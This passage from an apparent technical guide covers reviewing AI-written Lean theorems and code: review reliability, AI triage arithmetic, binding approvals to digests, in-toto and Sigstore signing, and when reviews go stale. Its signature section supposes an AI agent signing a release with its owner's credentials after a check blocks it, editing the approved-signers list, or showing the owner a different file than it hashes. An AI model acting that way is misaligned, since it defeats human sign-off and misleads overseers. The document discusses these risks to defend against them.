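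| "Every public function has a theorem" | Which functions have one | Whether each theorem covers the property that matters |
| "The overdraft fault has low severity" | Whether known callers check the balance | How much the bank could lose |
| "The overdraft fault is fixed" | Whether the failing example now passes | Whether the repair covers similar cases |
| "The audit found no other faults" | Which tools the auditor ran | Whether any faults remain |

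The second line is a small coverage map. Eigner and colleagues recommend rebuilding the map from the source, which catches missing entries, but if the same AI writes both maps, it may leave the same claims out of both.

Sienicki and Sienicki use four categories that make findings more precise:

- A confirmed error needs evidence such as a false statement or a reproducible counterexample.
- An unresolved gap is a necessary step that lacks enough justification.
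- An expository omission is a missing derivation that a reader can supply without changing the claim.
- "Verification incomplete" means that nobody has checked deeply enough to reach a conclusion.

The last category is especially useful for AI-written reports, which can otherwise make an unexamined part look faultless. Counting reports can also mislead, because the 18 assessments did not come from 18 independent reviewers. Sienicki and Sienicki also acknowledge that they contributed to the material they were evaluating.

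### What a signature means

Assurance and change-control standards generally require approval by an authorised person. SOC 2, a framework that accountants use to audit service companies, calls for a company to authorise, test and approve changes to its systems. PCI DSS, the security standard for payment cards, requires documented approval of changes to live systems. For manual reviews of custom code, it also requires a reviewer who knows about secure coding and did not write the code. Companies subject to the US Sarbanes–Oxley Act commonly have one person write a change to a financial system and another release it.

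These rules depend on the approver having understood the change. Suppose a developer asks an AI for 300 lines of code, finds them plausible and runs tests that the AI also wrote. A colleague glances at the result and approves it. The log then lists two people, just as it would if both had worked through the code. The separation of duties is also weaker than it looks, because neither person wrote the code or designed the tests.

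An approval is more honest when the signer states what they examined. For the ledger, the signer might write that they read all seven declarations in the review set, tested a transfer above the sender's balance and did not examine the code that reads payment messages. Somebody else can then see that this code still needs a review.

Sienicki and Sienicki call a report a human-accountable assessment if an identifiable reviewer is responsible for the final judgement and has checked the mathematics deeply enough to support it. A report can still qualify if AI helped with it or wrote the first draft. They distinguish human reviews done without significant AI help, human reviews done with such help, and AI-led reviews that a person has independently checked and adopted.

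Structural Explainability's draft specification, *Evidence Attribution*, sets a similar limit. AI-generated summaries and comments may support a human reviewer but must not satisfy a requirement for human review. The evidence must identify a person with the authority to give the approval. This is a sensible rule, although a name alone doesn't prove that the person did the review.

### A triage example

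If people can't read everything, an AI reviewer can select what they read. The following example is hypothetical. Out of 1,000 formal statements, 50 are wrong. An AI reviewer flags 80% of the wrong statements and mistakenly flags 10% of the sound ones:

```text
wrong statements flagged      50 × 80%     =   40
sound statements flagged     950 × 10%     =   95
statements a person reads     40 + 95      =  135
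statements cleared          1,000 − 135    =  865
wrong statements cleared      50 − 40      =   10
```

The person reads 135 statements instead of 1,000, and 10 errors remain among the 865 that the AI cleared. Four more remain if the person misses a tenth of the 40 errors in the flagged group.

A random sample of the cleared statements offers some protection. Suppose the person also reads 60 of them. The chance that the sample contains none of the 10 errors is:

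```text
(805/865) × (804/864) × … × (796/856)  ≈  0.49
```

So the person would find at least one error in the sample only about half the time. To raise that chance to 95%, they would have to read about 220 cleared statements, more than the AI flagged.

Finding no errors in a sample of 60 is therefore weak evidence that the rest are sound. Sampling is better for detecting whether the AI reviewer is performing much worse than expected. If 40 of the cleared statements were wrong, the sample would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

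The last three rows of this table apply the rates Mei and Douglas measured to the same 1,000 statements, to give an idea of what the numbers might be with real reviewers. ProofNet is a set of undergraduate mathematics problems, and FLMF contains formulas about special functions.

| Reviewer | Wrong statements caught | Sound statements flagged | A person reads | Errors cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
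| Hypothetical reviewer | 80% | 10% | 135 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 alone, ProofNet rates | 87% | 8% | 120 | 6 |
| Combined checks, ProofNet rates | 93% | 15% | 186 | 3 |
| Combined checks, FLMF rates | 98% | 45% | 478 | 1 |

The stricter checks leave fewer errors, but people must read much more. At the FLMF rates, a person would read nearly half the statements, and about nine in ten of those would be sound. The rates may not hold for other projects, because more than half the statements in both test sets were wrong and some of the FLMF errors were deliberate alterations.

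Triage can also use signs other than the AI's verdict. Eigner and colleagues would send a claim to a person if it has more than one reading, its read-back is incomplete, or tools disagree about it. A shared misreading produces none of these signs, so a person should read the statements where an error would do the most harm, even if no tool has flagged them, and a random sample of the rest.

### Approval without reading

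The triage example also assumes that a person assigned 135 statements reads them all. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of software developers who use AI coding agents, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code. About half found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 55% had difficulty with large or multi-file changes.

Some AI-written code receives little publicly recorded review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program) that AI agents had submitted to popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review. Of the rest, 59% had been reviewed only by AI agents, so about 16% of the total had any recorded human review. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment, so the share reviewed by a person is probably higher.

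People who take part in reviews don't always review independently. In the same study, 28% of human comments were attempts to steer an agent. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites similar findings. It also cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code, so AI authorship doesn't always lead to less effort. All these studies concern ordinary software, and reviewers of formal statements may behave differently.

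Reviewers who are short of time may ask the AI that wrote a change to explain it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that some reviewers do this when they find suspicious logic. The explanation can help them find the relevant lines, but it can also repeat the AI's mistake. For example, the ledger's AI might describe `Covered` as a routine safety condition without saying what happens to an uncovered transfer. The owner needs to know that, but the description is accurate enough that a reviewer may accept it without asking.

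Reviewers would do better to write down in a sentence what the theorem says before they read any summary. Amster and colleagues found that AI translators caught fewer faults when they saw the requirement first. People would plausibly benefit from this order too, although nobody seems to have tested it on people reading Lean.

Smaller changes also help, and some reviewers in *Plausible Is Not Enough* split AI-written changes into parts or reject them until a person can explain them. Reviewing statements before anyone proves them avoids wasting finished proofs on rejected statements. In a project described in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, two people or agents other than the author must approve each Lean statement before work on its proof begins.

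Seeded errors can show whether a particular reviewer is reading carefully. An organiser inserts known faults into some of the material, tells reviewers that the faults exist but not where they are, and removes them afterwards. Airports test baggage screeners in this way by adding fake weapons to X-ray images.

Suppose a reviewer finds 16 of 20 seeded faults and also 8 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as seeded ones, the reviewer catches about 80% of them, so the material contained about 10 real faults and about 2 remain. With only 20 seeded faults, however, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, so the number remaining could be anywhere from close to zero to six.

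The evidence for seeding errors in this field comes from software testing; for example, deliberate errors exposed weak tests in Philipp's verification farm. No published study seems to have seeded errors for people who review formal statements. Seeding should still reveal a reviewer who approves everything, since they would miss every seeded error. It is less reliable for estimating how many subtle errors remain, because an organiser can only plant the kinds of error that somebody has already thought of.

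## Binding a review to the exact version reviewed

Even a careful review is of little use if nobody can tell which version it covered. Suppose the ledger's owner reads `transfer_total`, finds that it matches the claim, and writes "reviewed and approved" in the project's README. A week later, an AI agent adds `[Subsingleton Account]` to the `variable` line while tidying up, so the theorem now applies only to ledgers with at most one account. Lean accepts the new version, and the README still contains the approval, although the owner never reviewed the change.

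Approving "the main branch" has the same problem. SLSA's *Source*, part of an industry set of security requirements for producing software, distinguishes revisions from named references. A revision is a fixed snapshot of a project's files, while a named reference such as `main` points to a revision and can later point to a different one. A release tag such as `v1.2` is supposed to keep pointing to the same revision, but Git, the version control system most programmers use, lets people move tags.

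In March 2025 an attacker with a leaked access token created a malicious commit for tj-actions/changed-files, a tool that about 23,000 code repositories used, and pointed almost all of the tool's existing tags at that commit. According to *gittuf a signed log for git refs* (2026), any project that fetched the tool by tag during the attack got the new code, which copied secrets into build logs. Someone who had approved the tool under one of those tags, then fetched it by that tag during the attack, would have received the attacker's code instead of the version they reviewed.

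### What a digest covers

A review record can identify the exact version reviewed by including a digest of the file. Anyone can then compare that digest with the digest of their own copy.

The digest doesn't show whether a change matters, since an extra space changes it as completely as a missing hypothesis does. It also covers only the bytes that went into it, so the digest of `Ledger.lean` would stay the same if Mathlib changed its definition of `Function.update`, which `transfer` uses.

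A Git commit identifier covers a whole project. Git computes an identifier for each file from its contents. For each folder, it makes a list of the names and identifiers of everything inside, called a tree, and computes an identifier for that list. A commit contains the identifier of the top folder's tree:

```text
commit → top-level tree → Ledger.lean
                        → lake-manifest.json
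                        → lean-toolchain
                        → tree for Tests → Overdraft.lean
```

If the AI changes `≤` to `<` in `Ledger.lean`, the file's identifier changes, so the top-level tree and the commit get new identifiers too. The commit also contains its author, its message and the identifiers of the commits before it, so nobody can alter the earlier history without changing the later identifiers (Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security*). Two commits can contain exactly the same files but have different identifiers, for example if their messages differ, so the tree identifier is better for comparing contents.

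Most Git repositories compute these identifiers with SHA-1, an old hash function for which researchers have produced two different files with the same digest. gittuf's *design-document.md*, which describes a security layer for Git, points out that Git signatures use stronger hash functions. But a commit's signature covers the commit's text, which refers to the files only through a SHA-1 identifier. Recording a SHA-256 digest of the important files as well takes little effort and avoids relying on SHA-1 to identify them.

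### Choosing what to hash

The best object to hash depends on what the reviewer judged.

| Object | Question its digest answers | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Source file | Is this the text the reviewer read? | Definitions in other files |
| Git commit | Are all the project's files the same? | Libraries and tools outside the repository |
| Elaborated statement and definitions | Does Lean interpret the theorem in the same way? | The proof, and any library definitions left out |
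| Dependency lock file | Does the project ask for the same library versions? | The copies actually on the computer |
| Toolchain | Is this the same version of Lean or the compiler? | The operating system and build settings |
| Compiled binary | Is this the program that somebody tested or signed? | The source it came from |

The elaborated statement is what Lean produces after filling in types, instances and assumptions from `variable` lines. Adding the assumption `[Subsingleton Account]` changes it, but adding a comment doesn't. The digest has to cover both this statement and the bodies of the definitions in the review set, because the statement refers to them only by name. A new version of Lean may represent the same statement differently, which would change the digest unnecessarily.

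In a Lean project, the lock file `lake-manifest.json` lists the exact commit of each library, including Mathlib, and `lean-toolchain` gives the Lean version. Both files are normally in the repository, so the commit identifier covers them. However, `lean-toolchain` contains only a version name, so a strict reviewer would also hash the copy of Lean they ran.

Digests can protect small pieces of code too. In the trust manifest, Philipp lists digests of the functions that print his checkers' verdicts, because no proof covers what these functions print.

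A judgement about what a statement means is easiest to bind to comparator's challenge file, because that file contains no real proof. The AI can replace the proof without changing the file's digest, so the owner doesn't have to read the statement again.

### From source to binary

People review source code, but computers run compiled binaries, so somebody has to check that the distributed binary matches the reviewed source. They can do this by compiling the source and comparing the result with the binary. This works only if the build is reproducible, which means that the same source, tools and settings always produce the same bytes. Many builds insert the current time or a folder name, so two builds of the same source can differ without any tampering, and comparing digests can't distinguish that difference from a malicious one.

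In Philipp's verification farm, the agent that rebuilds new work also compares its binaries bit for bit with the original agent's. Without a reproducible build, the recipient has to trust the build machine's record of which commit produced which binary.

A matching rebuild shows that the binary came from that source with those tools, but not that the compiler is correct, because a faulty compiler would give both people the same faulty program. For the bank, a matching rebuild would connect the running program to its Rust source, but not to the Lean theorem, which is about a separate model.

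### A review record for the ledger

The owner decided earlier that the ledger should reject any transfer the sender can't afford, and the AI revised `transfer` and `transfer_total` accordingly. The record below is for the revised theorem and uses the format of in-toto, a framework for signed statements about software. Every value beginning with `PLACEHOLDER` stands for a real digest or identifier.

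```json
{
  "_type": "PLACEHOLDER-in-toto-statement-v1",
  "subject": [{
    "name": "Challenge.lean",
    "digest": {"sha256": "PLACEHOLDER-challenge"}
  }],
  "predicateType": "urn:example:formal-statement-review:v1",
  "predicate": {
    "reviewer": "owner@bank.example",
    "role": "person",
    "question": "Does transfer_total match the frozen claim?",
    "claim": {
      "text": "No successful transfer changes the total.",
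      "sha256": "PLACEHOLDER-claim"
    },
    "context": {
      "repository": "bank/ledger",
      "gitCommit": "PLACEHOLDER-commit",
      "lockFileSha256": "PLACEHOLDER-lock-file",
      "toolchainSha256": "PLACEHOLDER-toolchain"
    },
    "criteria": [
      "Same objects, hypotheses, quantifiers and conclusion"
    ],
    "examined": [
      "All four declarations and the variable line",
      "A transfer of 5 from a balance of 3",
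      "A transfer of 3 from a balance of 3"
    ],
    "notExamined": [
      "The bank's Rust program",
      "Whether every affordable transfer succeeds"
    ],
    "assumptionsAccepted": [
      "The number of accounts is finite",
      "A balance has no upper limit"
    ],
    "verdict": "faithful",
    "reviewedOn": "2026-12-01",
    "expires": [
      "When the challenge, claim, lock file or toolchain changes",
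      "On 2027-12-01 at the latest"
    ]
  }
}
```

The `_type` field identifies the version of the in-toto format, and `subject` is the object under review. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, software matches subjects purely by digest, and the name is optional. The record therefore still matches `Challenge.lean` if the file is renamed, but it also matches an identical file in another project, which is one reason to include the repository in the record.

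A subject can have several digests, and in-toto counts the subject as matching if any one digest matches. Adding a SHA-256 digest beside a SHA-1 digest therefore gives no extra protection unless the person checking the record insists on SHA-256. An attestation can also have several subjects and applies to each separately. If the owner listed both the challenge file and the lock file as subjects, a reader could find a match for the first without noticing that the second had changed. For this reason, the ledger's record has a single subject, and the reader also has to compare the other digests.

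The `predicateType` identifies the kind of record, and the `predicate` contains its content. in-toto maintains a set of predicate types for common uses. Code review isn't among them, according to the documentation for autogov's *predicate* (2026), a software package that produces attestations. The type in the ledger's record is therefore invented, so the bank and anyone who relies on the record would have to agree on what its fields mean.

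The commit in the record shows where the owner found the challenge file, but a new commit doesn't by itself invalidate the review. Otherwise the owner would have to repeat the review whenever somebody fixed a typo in the README.

Each record should answer one question. A tool and an AI reviewer would produce separate records:

| Reviewer | Role | Subject | Question | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
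| Comparator, with its version | Tool | The project's commit | Does the project prove the theorem in `Challenge.lean` with only the permitted axioms? | Accepted |
| A language model, with its version and instructions | AI reviewer | `Challenge.lean` | Does a literal read-back match the claim? | No difference found |
| The ledger's owner | Person | `Challenge.lean` | Does the theorem match the frozen claim? | Faithful |

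If all three appeared as "approvals", a reader could mistake two automated results and one human judgement for three people's agreement.

### The signing envelope

Anybody could write the ledger's record and put the owner's address in it. To make it an attestation, the owner signs it and puts it in an envelope, whose layout JFrog's *Evidence Envelope* shows:

```json
{
  "payload": "PLACEHOLDER-record-in-base64",
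  "payloadType": "application/vnd.in-toto+json",
  "signatures": [{
    "keyid": "PLACEHOLDER-key",
    "sig": "PLACEHOLDER-signature"
  }]
}
```

The payload is the whole record, encoded in Base64 so that it fits safely inside another JSON file. The signature covers the payload and its type together. Sigstore's *package dsse* gives the exact text to sign, which for a record of 1,500 bytes would be:

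```text
DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json 1500 [the 1,500 bytes of the record]
```

The number 28 is the length of the type. Signing the type prevents an attacker from passing off the same bytes as a different kind of document, and the lengths mark where each part ends. The signature doesn't cover `keyid`, so a reader may use that field to look up a key but not to decide whether to trust that key.

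### Fulcio and Rekor

A signature is useful only if the reader knows whose key made it. Traditionally the signer keeps a private key for years and has to protect it and publish the matching public key. Sigstore, an open-source project, lets people sign with an ordinary online account instead. Sigstore's *Overview* describes the process:

1. A program called Cosign creates a new pair of keys on the owner's computer.
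2. The owner logs in to an account, for example with Google or GitHub.
3. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks the login and issues a certificate that links the new public key to the owner's email address.
4. Cosign signs the record and discards the private key.
5. Rekor, a public log, stores the record's digest, the signature and the certificate.

The certificate is valid for only ten minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*, so it will nearly always have expired by the time someone checks it. Rekor's timestamp shows that the owner signed while the certificate was still valid. People can add entries to Rekor but can't change or remove them. Automated systems can also get certificates, so a machine that runs comparator can sign the results under its own identity.

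Sigstore still depends on the security of the signer's account. Sigstore's *Security model* explains that Fulcio accepts a valid login as proof of identity. Someone who takes over the account can therefore get a genuine certificate in the signer's name. The certificate will appear in a public log, but Fulcio doesn't monitor that log for misuse, so the signer has to monitor it or ask somebody else to.

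### How existing systems record code review

SLSA (2025) introduced requirements for source code in version 1.2 of its specification, released that November. At level 4, the highest, two trusted persons must agree to every change to a protected branch. A trusted person is a human the organisation has authorised, so an AI reviewer doesn't count. A change submitted by a trusted person therefore needs review by one other trusted person, and a change submitted by an AI agent needs review by two.

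The approval must cover the final revision, including any changes made during the review. It applies only in its context, such as one branch of one repository, so reviewed code normally needs another review if it moves elsewhere. An organisation may permanently exempt trusted automation from these rules, so anyone relying on level 4 should ask whether it has done so.

SLSA leaves the format of the review record to each platform. Its standard attestation is a summary containing the commit, the repository, the policy and the level reached. The specification's list of permitted levels for the summary stops at 3, which looks like an oversight, since review becomes compulsory only at level 4. The summary also doesn't record which question the reviewers answered. SLSA requires only that they consider the security-relevant properties of the code.

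The autogov package retrieves a change's approvals from GitHub and stores each approver's account name, the time and the commit they approved. It also flags bots and anyone whose approval was for an earlier commit, and leaves them and the change's author out of its strictest count.

When autogov can't collect all the evidence, it marks the record as incomplete, and by default the record fails the check. A reviewed change can fail this way because GitHub doesn't always return the relevant pull request for a commit outside the main branch. Failing such changes is a nuisance for developers but much safer than treating missing evidence as approval.

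An autogov record is only as reliable as GitHub's account of what happened. Yelgundhalli and colleagues point out that users can't independently check the log of a forge, a service such as GitHub or GitLab. An administrator, or somebody who has stolen an administrator's account, can also switch off the review requirement, push a change and switch the requirement back on.

Their system, gittuf, lets reviewers sign their approvals themselves. The approvals are in-toto attestations, which gittuf stores in the repository. An approval of a change to the ledger's main branch would contain three fields:

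```text
TargetRef:     refs/heads/main
FromTargetID:  PLACEHOLDER (where main points before the change)
ToTargetID:    PLACEHOLDER (the file tree after the merge)
```

The reviewer approves the files that will result from merging the change, because two changes that are harmless separately can produce a fault together. If somebody else updates `main` before the merge, the starting point no longer matches the one used in the review, and the approval doesn't count for the new merge.

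gittuf also keeps a signed log of every update to a branch or tag. Anyone with a copy of the repository can check that an authorised key made each update and that enough other keys approved it. An approval from the key that made the update doesn't count as a second one. In tests on large repositories, including those of Git and Kubernetes, gittuf added less than 4% to storage and took under 0.59 seconds to verify each update. Its design document, last modified in May 2025, acknowledges that the software doesn't yet follow the planned verification procedure exactly.

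A gittuf approval shows which key agreed to which change, but has no field for the review's question, criteria or assumptions. The ledger would need both the approval and the review record, since the owner may have agreed to merge a change without judging whether a theorem matched its claim.

### Spearbit's signed audits for Arkis

The security firm Spearbit signs releases of Arkis, a lending system that runs on a blockchain. Spearbit's *How we independently verify and sign every Arkis release* explains that in an ordinary audit, the auditor reads the code at one commit and writes a report, but developers then add dependencies, compile the code and run deployment scripts. A lender who reads the report therefore has to trust that the deployed program is still the one the auditor reviewed.

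Arkis now packages each build in a sealed image with a signed record of how and where it was built. A Spearbit auditor takes the compiled code from the image, compiles the source on their own machine and compares the two byte for byte. The review continues only if they match. The auditor then looks for security faults and discusses them with Arkis, which fixes some and records its reasons for accepting others.

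Once satisfied, an auditor signs the exact build with Cosign, using a Fulcio certificate in their own name, and Rekor logs the signature. Arkis's release system rejects any build without this signature, and Arkis investigates any missing signature as an incident.

This combines a reproducible build, a named reviewer, and software that enforces the result, which is most of what the ledger needs and a much better basis for trust than a PDF report that identifies the project by name. But the only account of it here comes from the firm that sells the audits, and it gives no figures on how many releases auditors have refused or how many faults they missed. A lender should also ask for the list of accepted findings, because a signed release can contain faults that Arkis and the auditor know about. The signature is on the build, so the lender still has to confirm that the code on the blockchain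 came from that build.

### Reviews in git notes

CorvidLabs' *Record who vetted this change, and prove it* describes attest, a lighter tool for small projects that may not want certificates and a public log. It keeps review records in git notes, which are text attached to a commit without changing its identifier. Each record contains the reviewer's name, such as `agent:claude` or `human:leif`, a verdict, a confidence level and the test results. A project can set a policy that blocks a merge if the required records are missing.

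This needs no database or outside service, and it separates human reviewers from AI ones. But by default the tool accepts unsigned records, in which anybody can claim to be `human:leif`. In 2021, for example, an attacker added two commits to PHP's source code and falsely attributed them to two of its developers. A project can prevent such impersonation in its review records by linking each reviewer to a particular key, and should do so if it uses the records for approval.

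When attest takes its input from CorvidLabs' risk-scoring tool, it calculates confidence by subtracting the risk score from 100, so a change with a risk of 45 gets a confidence of 55%. That doesn't mean the change has a 55% chance of being correct.

Git doesn't normally copy notes when people push or fetch a branch, so the project has to make sure the review records are copied too. Each record also stays with its original commit. If a developer combines several commits into one before merging, the new commit has no review record, even if its files are identical to the reviewed ones.

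### What a signature proves

A valid signature on the ledger's record shows that a particular key signed those exact bytes. With Sigstore, it also shows that whoever used the key had access to the owner's account at the time. The signature can't show that the owner was at the keyboard, opened `Challenge.lean` or understood it.

The signature is still useful because it makes the owner answerable for the record's contents. If the owner didn't read all four declarations, others can trace the record's false statement to the owner.

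This value disappears if an AI agent can sign as the owner. Suppose the agent that maintains the ledger runs on the owner's laptop, where the owner is already logged in. The agent tries to publish a release, and the release script stops because the owner's signature is missing. Running the signing command is an obvious fix, and an agent might do it without intending to deceive. The signature would look exactly like one the owner had made. Philipp's trust manifests, which no outside party has signed, have a related weakness.

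Agents should have their own accounts and sign their records as AI reviewers. The owner should sign from a device or login that the agents can't access, preferably with a hardware key that needs a physical touch. But touching the key doesn't show the owner what they're signing. An agent could display one version of `Challenge.lean` and put another version's digest in the record, so the owner should open the file and compute its digest on the separate device.

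The list of people whose signatures count needs the same protection. An agent that can't use the owner's key but can edit this list could add its own key. gittuf addresses this by requiring several people to sign changes to its policy.

Access tokens are another weak point because they work for anybody who has a copy. The attacker who moved the tj-actions tags used one from a maintainer's bot account. SLSA is considering a ban on such tokens in a future version. If an attacker gets a gittuf reviewer's key, the project has to remove the key from its policy, reverse any malicious changes and mark the corresponding log entries as invalid.

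### Checking somebody else's record

Suppose another company wants to use the bank's ledger and receives the project with the owner's signed record. It can check them as follows:

1. Compute the SHA-256 digest of its own copy of `Challenge.lean` and compare it with the subject.
2. Check the signature on the envelope with the public key in the certificate, and check that Fulcio issued the certificate.
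3. Confirm that Rekor logged the signature while the certificate was valid.
4. Compare the account in the certificate with the company's own list of people who may make this judgement, and with the reviewer named in the record.
5. Compare the digests of the claim, the lock file and the toolchain with its own copies.
6. Run comparator to confirm that the project it received proves the theorem in `Challenge.lean`.
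7. Read the question, the assumptions, the parts that the owner didn't examine and the expiry conditions.

Software can do the first six steps and should reject the project if any of them fails or any information is missing. The seventh needs a person. The owner accepted that balances have no upper limit, which may be fine for the bank's model but not for a company whose program stores balances as `u64` numbers.

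An old version of the project can pass every step. *gittuf a signed log for git refs* describes how a hostile server can move a branch back to an earlier, validly signed commit. If the bank has since corrected a fault in the ledger, the company could receive the faulty version along with a genuine review of it. The company therefore needs to confirm the current version from another source. gittuf's log helps, but a server could hold back the latest entries. Its designers leave this attack out of their threat model because developers who talk to each other would notice it. An outside company might not notice, so it should ask the bank directly.

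The fifth step will probably fail most often for innocent reasons. If the company uses a newer version of Mathlib, its lock file will have a different digest and the owner's record won't cover the company's copy. The owner's judgement may still be right, since most changes to Mathlib have nothing to do with ledgers, but the company can't tell that from the digest.

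## Deciding when a change makes a review stale

If a company uses a newer copy of Mathlib than the ledger's owner did, it might keep a review that no longer holds and rely on a theorem whose meaning has changed since anyone read it. It might also discard a review that still holds and pay someone to reread the same definitions.

For a bank, the first error is usually worse. But the second wastes hours, and a reviewer who has to approve the same text every week will probably stop reading it.

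The simplest rule ties each review to the digest of the whole repository and discards the review whenever that digest changes. Any change inside the repository changes the digest, so the rule avoids the first error for all such changes. But it leads to the second error constantly. Adding a test or shortening a proof would discard the owner's judgement about `transfer_total`, though neither affects it. AI agents make this worse because they can produce dozens of commits a day. The rule also misses changes outside the repository, such as a new program that calls the ledger.

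### Approvals on GitHub and Gerrit

A pull request's diff consists of the lines it adds and removes. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes an optional setting that records the diff when somebody approves the pull request and dismisses the approval if the diff later changes. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that without this setting, a developer can get approval for one version and merge another.

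The same lines can behave differently in a different program, so GitHub also checks the merge base, the last commit that the pull request and its target branch share. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) announced that approvals would become stale when the merge base changes, although GitHub preserves most of them if the new base introduces no new changes. The update also closed two loopholes. GitHub had accepted merge commits made locally, even when they contained unreviewed changes. It had also combined approvals from separate pull requests that pointed to the same commit, so somebody could merge code even if no single pull request had enough approvals.

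In Lean, an approval can still stand after a change elsewhere alters what the approved theorem means. Suppose a pull request adds a theorem about `transfer`, and the owner approves it. An agent then changes `setBalance`, which is in another file, and merges that change into `main`. If nobody updates the first pull request's branch, its diff and merge base stay the same, so the approval stands. Once that pull request is merged, the theorem is about a version of `transfer` that the owner has never read. A project can reduce this risk by requiring branches to be up to date before merging, since updating a branch changes its merge base.

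GitHub also offers a milder setting that keeps older approvals in force but requires someone other than the author of the latest push to approve it. GitHub recommends dismissing stale approvals instead if maintainers are worried about people adding unapproved content to an approved pull request. Administrators can bypass all these rules unless the project turns that exception off.

Gerrit, a code-review tool that the Android project uses, lets each project choose which votes carry over to a new version of a proposed change. Gerrit's *Review Labels* gives different defaults for its two standard kinds of vote:

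- A Code-Review vote, which a person normally casts, carries over if the diff and the commit message are the same, even when the change now builds on a newer version of the project.
- A Verified vote, which a testing system normally casts, carries over only if the diff and the project underneath it are both the same. The commit message can differ.

These defaults are reasonable for ordinary code, because tests depend on the whole program and are easy to repeat, while a person reviewing again would see the same lines. The Code-Review default is risky for Lean, however, because the newer version of the project may contain a different `setBalance`.

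Projects can also carry votes over under a condition called `has:unchanged-files`. Despite its name, it compares only the list of files that the change touches. An agent could therefore replace `≤` with `<` in `Ledger.lean` and keep every vote.

Gerrit treats objections differently from approvals. A Code-Review vote of −2 blocks the change in every later version until the reviewer withdraws it. This is sensible because a new version may not have dealt with the objection.

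### Extending an old review

GitHub and Gerrit either keep an approval or drop it. Mozilla's cargo-vet, which records audits of the Rust packages a project uses, lets an auditor extend an old review to a new version by auditing only the difference between the two. If one person audits version 1.0 and another audits the difference between 1.0 and 1.1, the two audits together cover 1.1.

Under Mozilla's *Audit Entries*, the second auditor must certify that the required properties still hold in the new version, not just that the difference looks harmless. The auditor must read as much of the old version as needed to certify this. According to Mozilla's *How it Works*, the tool finds the smallest difference from a version that somebody has already audited.

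The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, has a more formal process. An independent laboratory evaluates a product, and a national authority certifies that exact version. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), from the board that develops the standard, describes what happens when the product changes:

1. The developer identifies the certified version and the evidence behind its certificate.
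2. The developer describes each change to the product and to the way the company develops it.
3. For each piece of evidence, such as the design, the tests or the vulnerability analysis, the developer works out whether a change affects it.
4. The developer updates the evidence, tests the new version and sends the authority an impact analysis report.
5. The authority decides whether the changes have a minor or a major effect on the assurance.

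If the effect of the changes is minor, the certificate extends to the new version and the authority publishes a report of the changes. If it is major, a laboratory evaluates the product again, reusing its earlier results for the parts that the changes don't affect.

The amount of code that changed doesn't determine whether a review is stale, because a change to one small part may undermine the assurance while a change throughout the product may leave it intact. A new product name is a minor change, but a new security requirement is a major one even if the code stays the same. Bug fixes can be minor or major.

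The Swedish certification body follows a newer version of CCDB's document, version 3.1 of February 2024, according to CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025). In the EU, ENISA's *EUCC Guidelines on assurance continuity* (2025) adds practical examples of minor and major changes, which suggests that developers find the distinction hard to apply.

The impact analysis is the part most worth copying for formal proofs, because it identifies which evidence a change affects. But the developer writes it, and the 2021 process assumes that the authority has an appropriate level of trust in the developer. An AI agent's account of its own change doesn't warrant that trust. For Lean, software can produce the list of affected statements instead.

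### A digest over the review set

The rule proposed below is based on Yanahama and Sannai's Compass rule, which ignores theorem proofs but follows the bodies of definitions. The proposed rule has not been tested on real projects.

```text
digest(theorem)    = hash(statement,
                          digests of what the statement uses)
digest(definition) = hash(type, body,
                          digests of what the type and body use)
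digest(axiom)      = hash(name, statement,
                          digests of what the statement uses)

statement digest   = hash(digests of the target theorems,
                          digests of all the project's axioms)

review digest      = hash(statement digest, lock file, toolchain)
```

A program computes these digests from the elaborated statements and definitions. In the ledger, the digest of `setBalance` goes into the digest of `transfer`, which goes into the digest of `transfer_total`. A change to the body of `setBalance` therefore changes all three digests. None of them depends on the lemma `total_split`, because only the proof of `transfer_total` uses it.

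Where one declaration refers to another, the program replaces the name with a digest, so renaming a definition doesn't change any digests. But the program has to keep the names of axioms, structures and other inductive types. Suppose a project has two structures, `Pounds` and `Dollars`, each holding one natural number. Lean treats them as different types, but without their names they would have the same digest. An AI could then change a function to return dollars instead of pounds without changing the function's digest. The program has to keep the names of opaque constants, whose bodies Lean doesn't let proofs use, for the same reason.

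Some declarations depend on each other. For example, a `Folder` may contain a list of `Entry` objects, and an `Entry` may be another `Folder`. Neither digest can be computed first, because each depends on the other. The program therefore hashes the two types and their constructors as a group, with each reference to a member replaced by that member's position in the group. Each member's digest is a hash of the group's digest and the member's position.

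The calculation stops at Lean's standard library and Mathlib, as Compass does, and uses only the names of their declarations. The lock file and the toolchain identify which versions of those declarations the project uses. Storing their digests separately, as well as in the combined review digest, lets a reader see which part has changed.

This rule determines when a person has to reread the statement. The machine checks should still run after every change to the project, because a change can invalidate a theorem's proof without altering its statement, for instance if an agent breaks a lemma the proof uses.

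A different digest doesn't always mean a different theorem. Suppose an agent replaces `Function.update l a n` in `setBalance` with an if-then-else expression that does the same thing. The digest changes, and the rule asks for a human review that nobody needs. A tool can often avoid this by keeping the old definitions under the prefix `Old` and asking for a proof that the two versions agree:

```lean
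theorem setBalance_same (l : Ledger Account) (a : Account) (n : Nat) :
    setBalance l a n = Old.setBalance l a n
```

If Lean accepts this, the owner's judgement about the old definition also applies to the new one. The tool should write the statement itself so the agent can't weaken it.

### Seven changes to the ledger

The changes below are to the ledger with ten declarations, whose theorem still has the hypothesis `Covered`. Assume the owner approved this hypothesis because the bank's payment page refuses any payment above the sender's balance. The "repository rule" discards the review when any file changes, and the "finer rule" discards it when the review digest changes.

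| Change | Digests that change | What to repeat | Which rule errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent rewrites the proof of `total_split` | Repository | Machine verdict | The repository rule discards a sound review |
| An agent makes `setBalance` return the ledger unchanged | Repository, statement | Human review and machine verdict | Neither |
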